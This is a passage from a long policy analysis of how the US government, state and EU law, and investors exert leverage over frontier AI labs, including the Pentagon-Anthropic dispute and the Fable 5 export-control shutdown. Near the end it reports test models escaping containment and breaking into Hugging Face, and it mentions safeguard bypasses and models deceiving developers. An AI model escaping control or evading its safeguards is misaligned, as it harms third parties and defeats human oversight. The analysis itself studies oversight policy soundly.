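| **On breach** | Only contractual remedies, since Anthropic cannot block a use | OpenAI says it could terminate, but has not disclosed the notice or dispute procedures |

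After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on March 2. The main one bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could leave the promise with little effect. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it produced profiles of 40 Americans, the Pentagon could say it had not intended to monitor them. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using its services.

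If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI has more practical control than Anthropic had. Its classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, could block a request immediately, whereas Anthropic could only have complained afterwards, if it had found out. Washington Technology points out that the Pentagon objected to a company constraining the military and then signed a deal that may let another company do so through software.

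It is unclear what would happen if one of OpenAI's safeguards blocked a lawful use. Under Hegseth's strategy, officials are to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests that the Pentagon would want the safeguard removed. Altman told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

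### Exclusion costs more than the contract

Anthropic told the California court that full enforcement of the ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means $2 billion, the loss would be ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* reported that, according to Anthropic's lawyer, at least 100 customers, from drug makers to financial technology firms, had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

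A threat of this kind changes the bargaining formula because it makes refusal worse than losing the sale. Suppose an agreement is worth $200 million to a lab, which could earn $150 million by using the same staff elsewhere. The lab would accept conditions that cost it up to $50 million. Now suppose that refusing would also lead to an exclusion that costs the lab $2 billion in other business, and that the exclusion has a 50% chance of surviving in court. Refusing is now worth $150 million minus an expected $1 billion, so the lab would accept conditions costing up to $1.05 billion, 21 times as much as before, even though the government is offering no more money.

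The evidence that this works is mixed. The multibillion-dollar estimate came from a company asking a court for help, and Lin's injunction stopped the broadest measures after a month, so nobody saw their full effect. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was still about twelve times that of a year earlier, and investors bought its shares in a record offering in November. Anthropic also didn't give in. It said dropping the limits would undermine the reason it was founded, a loss that the formula can include but an official can't easily estimate.

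The threat may work better on companies that watched the dispute than on Anthropic itself. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Tillipman expects firms to accept whatever terms the government wants, even terms that are bad for both sides. This effect would be hard to measure, because a company that gives in quietly leaves no court record.

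### A customer can ask for less safety

Most arguments for using procurement to make AI safer depend on the government asking for more precautions than the vendor would take by itself. In this case, the vendor wanted to restrict two dangerous uses, and the government wanted those restrictions removed. Hegseth's strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend.

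The Pentagon did want some safeguards. It vetted Anthropic's security and tested each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. Buyers tend to be stricter about dangers to their own work, such as spies or a model that fails in use, than about dangers to people outside the contract, such as Americans whose data the military might analyse.

One could also think that the Pentagon was right about who should decide and that the two limits were still sensible. Congress could write them into law, which would bind every supplier without leaving the decision to a company. Daniel Castro makes this case in an article summarised in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026). He also wants the Pentagon to publish a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability.

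The government has tried to extend its approach to civilian purchases. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, published a draft clause. It would have required vendors to allow their AI to be used for any lawful government purpose, and barred AI systems from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the vendor's own "discretionary policies". Read literally, the ban could apply to refusals based on a lab's rules against helping with weapons or cyberattacks, if an official's request was lawful.

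GSA revised the draft after objections and took comments until August 3. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major concerns, including about the draft's "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Around October 1, GSA issued the final language as a deviation, which lets an agency change its own purchasing rules before the formal rulemaking is finished. The deviation took effect on October 19, covers new contracts and includes some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). A formal rule is still to come, so the terms could change again.

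### The military's dependence on Claude

Anthropic was the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks. The military reached Claude partly through Maven, a system run by the contractor Palantir, and reportedly used it to propose targets in the campaign against Iran. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement. Hegseth's order also shows this dependence, since it called Anthropic a security risk but required the company to keep working for six months.

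This dependence did not get Anthropic its two exceptions. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had Pentagon agreements, so officials could plan to replace Claude within 180 days, whereas buyers of the F-35 have had no comparable aircraft. Switching still takes work, because contractors have to rebuild and retest software that relies on a particular model. Microsoft warned the California court that having to alter products immediately could hamper soldiers.

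A lab's bargaining power also rises when it has something its competitors lack. In April 2026, weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was making available for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei had talks with senior White House officials that the company called productive, and news outlets reported that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using the model. A government that wants early access to the best model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that makes it, even while fighting it in court.

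### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls the government's approach "regulation by contract" and thinks it is the wrong way to decide questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only its signatories, so the Pentagon can get different terms from another lab. The public often cannot read these contracts. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote a clause on domestic surveillance within days because of a backlash from users and employees, not a formal review. Altman announced the change on social media.

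AI companies also have weak means of enforcing contract terms against the government. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and claim money later. The Pentagon used "other transaction agreements" for the labs in 2025. These fall outside the law that governs such claims, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. If another contractor has built the model into its own product, the developer may have no direct agreement with the government about that use. By the time a company terminates an agreement over misuse, the misuse has already happened, and in wartime the government might not allow the company to terminate.

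Anke Allenhöfer is more hopeful about contracts. Her article for the Lieber Institute recommends setting legal requirements before a military buyer chooses a product. She agrees that only regulation can set durable, uniform standards, but thinks governments should use procurement until regulation arrives, and afterwards for details too technical to put in a law. A contract could require a new legal review whenever the supplier retrains a system, and require the supplier to fix any problems the review finds. If several large military buyers used similar criteria, companies might apply them to everything they sell.

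Her argument is most convincing for equipment that a company designs for the armed forces, such as a drone that identifies targets. A frontier lab makes its main design decisions for a commercial market in which the Pentagon is a small customer. The Pentagon can still influence the versions built for it. Anthropic made dedicated Claude models for national security users, and officials could have asked for extra tests of those models as easily as they asked for fewer restrictions. But the lab trains its most capable models for all its customers, and most of the dangers that worry safety researchers could arise during training, before officials have a model to inspect or refuse.

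## How much control over AI labs does the government have as a regulator?

A law could cover training runs that a Pentagon contract does not, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Federal officials have instead used two older kinds of law, one that Congress wrote to keep factories supplying the armed forces and another that it wrote to control exports.

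### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. Two of its powers matter for AI. Under Title I, the government can make a company accept an order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Under Title VII, it can collect information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, to find out what industry can produce. Wilfully defying a priority order is a crime, though the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

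President Biden used the power to demand information in an executive order of October 30, 2023. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too. The Cairo Review notes that Commerce then moved towards permanent reporting rules. The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

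Biden's order let officials see what the labs were doing but not stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly on a safety test. Even so, Republicans and the industry saw the order as an overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. They had a reasonable legal argument, since Congress wrote the power the order relied on for surveys of industrial capacity, which don't obviously cover the strength of a chatbot's safeguards. Trump revoked the order before any court decided the question.

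Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two limits relied on the Act's other power, over priority orders. The Commerce Department's regulations allow a supplier to turn down a priority order if the customer refuses the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not sell. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted a model Anthropic already sold, and that limits on what a customer does with a product are not ordinary terms of sale. The Pentagon's case would have been weaker if it had needed Anthropic to retrain Claude, because that comes close to ordering a company to invent a new product.

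Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, and Axios reported in the summer that Trump had not invoked the Act, so the law went untested. The government had earlier used the Act to ask about labs' safeguards, and the threat showed that it could also try to use the Act to remove them.

### The Fable 5 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5 for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected organisations working on defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned of a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

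Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complied even though it objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A wilful breach of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

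Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both examine. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and provides for interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence for an export because of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will use the item. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Commerce can send one privately and without notice.

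The order was lawful only if using a model over the internet counts as an export, and this is the weakest part of the government's case. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

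The letter was also much broader than the military-intelligence rule it cited. That rule concerns certain countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's licence requirement applied equally to Canadians and Russians, whatever their occupation.

In the government's favor, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. It adds that Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away its technology, because a rival could train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the export rules do not usually treat the mere possibility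 of extracting a technology as its release.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

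No court had settled any of this before the order ended. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual law on judicial review, so companies have fewer grounds to challenge them.

### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

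On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

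Reuters saw the letter in which Lutnick lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments.

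Anthropic set out its own version in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It made four commitments:

1. Government testers would get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them.
2. The company would quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
3. It would assign staff and "a significant compute allocation" to joint research and government testing.
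4. It would work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier labs.

Anthropic did not say how many days of access or how much computing power it would provide. It also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but wrongly flags more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The shutdown did get a known weakness fixed within weeks, but if that assessment is right, the weakness was not a serious one.

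The 2018 export law gives Commerce no general right to test models that a lab hasn't released. Lutnick got Anthropic to promise that access because the company wanted to sell its best model again. The deal therefore worked much like a condition of funding, except that the government offered permission to sell instead of money. The highway regulator NHTSA also used a settlement to get far more information from Cruise, but only after the company had broken a reporting rule. Commerce did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule before it switched off the product.

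Export control is also a clumsy way to manage this kind of danger, because it restricts access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while foreign researchers at the company lost access. Rozenshtein warned that the order could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem. Export control is even weaker against open models, since the regulations generally exempt published software.

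### Voluntary review

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order that appeared to rule out anything like it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining "covered frontier models". The NSA director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A lab can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing one.

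OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first big test of the arrangement, although the framework did not exist yet. The company showed officials what the model could do, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick on June 24. Two days later, OpenAI released it to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the government had requested this. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman told staff this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

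The general release followed on July 9. A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one (Axios, 2026). That may be legally correct, but OpenAI was negotiating while its main competitor's best model was off the market because the same department had ordered it.

Kessler was open about the connection. When a congressman asked him how the government could make the next lab come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The lawyers at Just Security argue that the administration could not have created a compulsory permit system without statutory authority, which the June order does not invoke. But the administration can get much of the same effect without asking Congress by combining a voluntary process with the threat of an export-control letter.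 The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the process voluntary "in name only".

The White House showed companies the framework on August 4 and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people at the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the lab must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

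Axios reported in September that attendees could not photograph or scan the framework, so the companies that are supposed to follow it are partly relying on memory. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules". There are reasons to keep the hacking tests classified, since publishing them would tell attackers what to look for and let labs train their models to pass, but it is much harder to see why the definition of a covered model needs to be secret. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) went through what outsiders did not know about it.

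### Who does the testing

Kessler told Congress that Commerce relied on CAISI to assess the risks of frontier models, but the centre's budget is tiny. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the figure at $11 million, and Axios reported an operating budget of $15 million. Even $15 million is only about what Anthropic took in every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

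| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Current budget, by different counts | $10–15 million |
| Bill approved by the House science committee | $20 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| Institute for Progress's estimate of what CAISI needs | $84 million |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte's estimate | About $100 million |

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, worked out what CAISI would need in order to do the jobs Trump's AI action plan gives it. Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill that would establish CAISI in law, proposed raising the centre's budget to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what it would need. More money would not solve everything, since the experts CAISI wants can earn much more at the companies it tests. Still, $100 million is less than a tenth of what the FDA spends on drug reviews.

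Anthropic's promise of staff and computing power helps fill this gap, but it makes the tester depend on the company whose model it tests. The FDA's pooled fees protect it from pressure by any single company, but a lab that volunteered computing power could quietly provide less of it after a bad review.

### What binding laws let officials see and stop

California was the first state to pass a safety law aimed at frontier labs. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days and send it summaries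 of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar rules but gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal from the final law.

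Officials in California and New York can punish a lab for hiding something but cannot order it to hold back a model. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, roughly eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. New York can fine a lab $3 million for repeat violations. Small fines may be enough to make labs file reports, because filing is cheap and getting caught would be embarrassing, but they would not stop a lab from releasing a model it expected to earn billions.

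The state laws may not last in their present form either. Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, and that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic could be fined up to about $2 billion.

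If a test would cost a lab $500 million in delayed sales, a $2 billion fine would deter the lab from skipping it as long as the lab thought the chance of being caught was above one in four. A $1 million fine would not deter the lab even if it were certain to be caught. The Commission can also bar the model from a very large market, although the lab could still sell it elsewhere.

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require premarket approval for advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, still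 a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

| | Status in December 2026 | What officials can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Export-control letter** | Used once, then lifted | Nothing new, unless the lab offers it in a deal | Access by foreigners, and in practice by everyone |
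| **White House framework** | Voluntary and unpublished | Closed models, shortly before release | Nothing directly |
| **SB 53** | In force | Plans, release reports, serious incidents and summaries of internal risks | Nothing directly |
| **RAISE Act** | From January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Nothing directly |
| **EU AI Act** | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, serious incidents and the model itself | Sale or use in the EU |
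| **FRONTIER Act** | Proposed | Evaluations | Dangerous models |
| **MONITOR Act** | Proposed | Evaluations before release | Release without approval |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft | Work inside the lab | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond a set pace |

Anthropic said during the Fable dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, which would apply to Anthropic too. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also favours legislation, because the next president can undo an executive measure as easily as Trump undid Biden's reporting order. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, and the labs are growing so fast that the industry could be very different by then.

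### Harm before release

Most of these rules start to apply around the time a lab releases a model, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) says that they roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Anthropic later confirmed three incidents of its own. In response, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026).

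A lab might train a model from January to March, let its staff use it from April, and release it in September. Under the White House framework, federal testers would probably first see it in August, because officials have asked for models as close as possible to public release. The limits on staff access would also begin then, after employees had been using the model for four months. California's emergency office might get a summary of the internal risks in the summer. The European Commission would hear about the model first, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and a lab planning a large training run would know this from the start.

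Testing late makes some sense because officials can learn little about a finished model from a half-trained one. The government would also need fewer officials if they examined only models meant for public use. But Fortune (2026) notes that critics have long called internal use a blind spot, and the escapes gave them a concrete example.

Incident reporting would at least let officials learn about an escape quickly. Axios found that the White House framework had no process for public incident reports, and that the state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a lab's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that hurts nobody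 can therefore fall outside both clauses.

OpenAI alone decided to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. According to OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model passes from researchers to other staff, and another before release.

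The pauses slowed OpenAI down in a close race, so they are evidence that a lab will sometimes stop without an order. But OpenAI also decided what counted as a fix and when to start again, and no federal official had clear legal power to make it wait longer. Export controls would have been of little use because the company was not offering the model to anyone.

A law could cover training without requiring officials to judge unfinished models. It could require labs to keep training runs off the internet, report within a day any model that escapes containment, and let inspectors test that containment. US rules on dangerous pathogens work roughly this way, since inspectors check a laboratory's containment without first deciding whether the research is worthwhile. OpenAI's new precautions suggest that at least one wealthy lab has the technical means to follow such rules.

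In Europe, the argument is about whether existing law already reaches this far. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, but some lawyers think the incidents are beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, adds that a company's purely internal use of its own model is generally exempt if it does not affect people's rights.

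The Commission could answer from the same text. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's computers is plainly no longer confined to the lab. OpenAI could reply that the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an escape is not. Labs must also notify the Commission of a large model before training ends, which suggests that lawmakers did not want officials to wait for release. And the recital would not protect a lab whose internal use of a model had harmed outsiders' rights.

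Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. If the lawyers' reading of the exemption prevails, the Commission could fine a lab for a break-in by one of its models only if the lab had already released the model.

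## Who gains a hold on AI labs that depend on private money?

Investors and suppliers can make demands of a frontier lab without waiting for a statute, because the lab needs what they provide. Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) developed this idea into resource dependence theory, which holds that an outsider gains power over an organisation by controlling something it needs and can't easily get elsewhere. In the bargaining formula for funding conditions, such an outsider offers a large V and leaves the organisation with a small A.

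Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, trace this view of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who noted that two parties can have power over each other. General Motors, for example, needed car bodies from Fisher Body, while Fisher needed GM's orders. An organisation can reduce its dependence by finding other suppliers, by growing so large that a government would rescue it, or by giving a supplier a seat on its board. Davis and Cobb find the general idea hard to dispute but the evidence for specific predictions weaker. The early studies compared whole industries, so their findings may not apply to individual companies, and by the 1990s big American companies rarely shared directors with their main suppliers.

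### What each backer can demand

| | What it can demand | Does its interest favour safety? |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic investors** | Terms for money they have promised but not yet paid | Partly: a disaster would hurt their stake, but so would slow growth |
| **Cloud providers** | Payment, and compliance with their rules of use | Yes, where misuse threatens their own systems, customers or reputation |
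| **Chip makers** | Advance orders and prompt installation | Weakly, since they earn more when labs build faster |
| **Lenders** | Repayment, and higher interest after a breach | Yes, where an accident could stop the lab repaying |
| **Public shareholders** | Accurate disclosure, and compensation if the company misleads them | Partly, like other investors, but they have little say |

Anthropic's stock market filings from autumn 2026 show many of these relationships. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven technology companies bought $26 billion of shares alongside the November listing, and that five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Those shares carry no general vote, and neither do the shares held by Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company.

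Investors who have already paid a lab have little left to withhold, so those who have only promised money have more control over it. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion on hand. But Google tied $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A lab that held back a model for more safety tests might miss such a target and lose the money. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. The pressure has probably eased since the listing, because Google paid $10 billion early and, according to Zinner, only another $10 billion is still due.

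A lender gains nothing extra if a risky model succeeds but could lose its money if the model causes a disaster, so it has more reason than a shareholder to want caution. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of rent on chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but any that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. But Broadcom also supplies the equipment and bought about $1 billion of shares, so it profits from growth as well.

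Cloud providers probably have the strongest hold. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing and must pay much of it however little it uses, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In line with the theory, it has spread its orders among several suppliers. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had signed deals for up to five gigawatts of capacity with Amazon, five with Google and Broadcom, and access to the Colossus machines through SpaceX. It could therefore survive a dispute with one provider, but no rival provider has five gigawatts to spare, which is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Several of these suppliers also build competing models. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

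Anthropic's public shareholders can vote, but they can't outvote the founders. A single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the general vote, and everyone who bought ordinary shares divides the other 49.9%. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reports that several large public pension plans stand to gain from the listing. Such funds may care about more than Anthropic's profits, because they invest across the whole economy, which a serious AI accident could damage. They can sell their shares or complain, but they can't replace a director.

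### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

One unnamed source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other technology leaders told senior officials in June 2026 that they were worried about security risks in Anthropic's newest models, shortly before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, 2026). Jassy reportedly said researchers had used Fable 5 to get information for cyberattacks (Constantin, *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, 2026). Amazon did not confirm the details but said that large cloud providers regularly take part in security discussions (Ferra.ru, *Amazon предупреждал власти США о рисках новых моделей Anthropic*, 2026).

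Amazon had a lot to lose from a crackdown. Its stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April, and Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Amazon also sells Claude to its own business customers. These interests make it less likely that Jassy raised the alarm frivolously. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and it would have had to explain its silence if it had kept quiet about the bypass and criminals had later used it. The public accounts do not show which of these motives mattered, or whether Jassy expected officials to go as far as they did.

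Whatever the motive, Amazon's influence came from what it knew, and it needed no vote or contractual right. It had what Hood calls nodality, which the government lacked. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. They have the engineers and daily access to the models that CAISI can't afford. However, a cloud company doesn't have to publish its criteria or explain its decisions, and it might report a competitor's flaw more readily than one in its own model. A law requiring every large cloud provider to report serious bypasses, including those in its own models, would reduce that risk.

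### Does private money weaken safety commitments?

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to report regularly on risk.

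Anthropic's critics issued a public statement against the company in November. Anthropic could use its reasoning to excuse almost anything, since there will usually be a less careful competitor. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus gives this worry some support. He thinks the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

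The case for blaming private money starts with the cost of stopping. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers. About 80% of that spending went on the kind of work a pause would interrupt, and the company would still owe much of the money during a pause. It could sell some of the spare capacity to customers, but probably not all of it at short notice. Keeping a promise to pause had therefore become extremely expensive, though it would have cost a start-up little in 2023.

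It is harder to show that investors caused the change. No public evidence suggests that any of them asked for it, and Anthropic was not short of cash. It had raised money that month at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic said it made the change because of competition, which also led the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA, both publicly funded, to override safety advice. That same week, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, at the risk of losing billions in sales. A lab that depended on Pentagon funding could hardly have done so. Competition therefore seems a better explanation than investor pressure, although private finance gave Anthropic more to lose by falling behind.

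The labs have tried to protect safety decisions from their investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that the public-benefit duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. That would suggest they expect the duty to affect how the company is run.

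The trust did not prevent the February decision, though, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. In early October, loops (2026) complained in an online post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that the trust's founding agreement was still secret. Anthropic published the agreement with the prospectus less than three weeks later.

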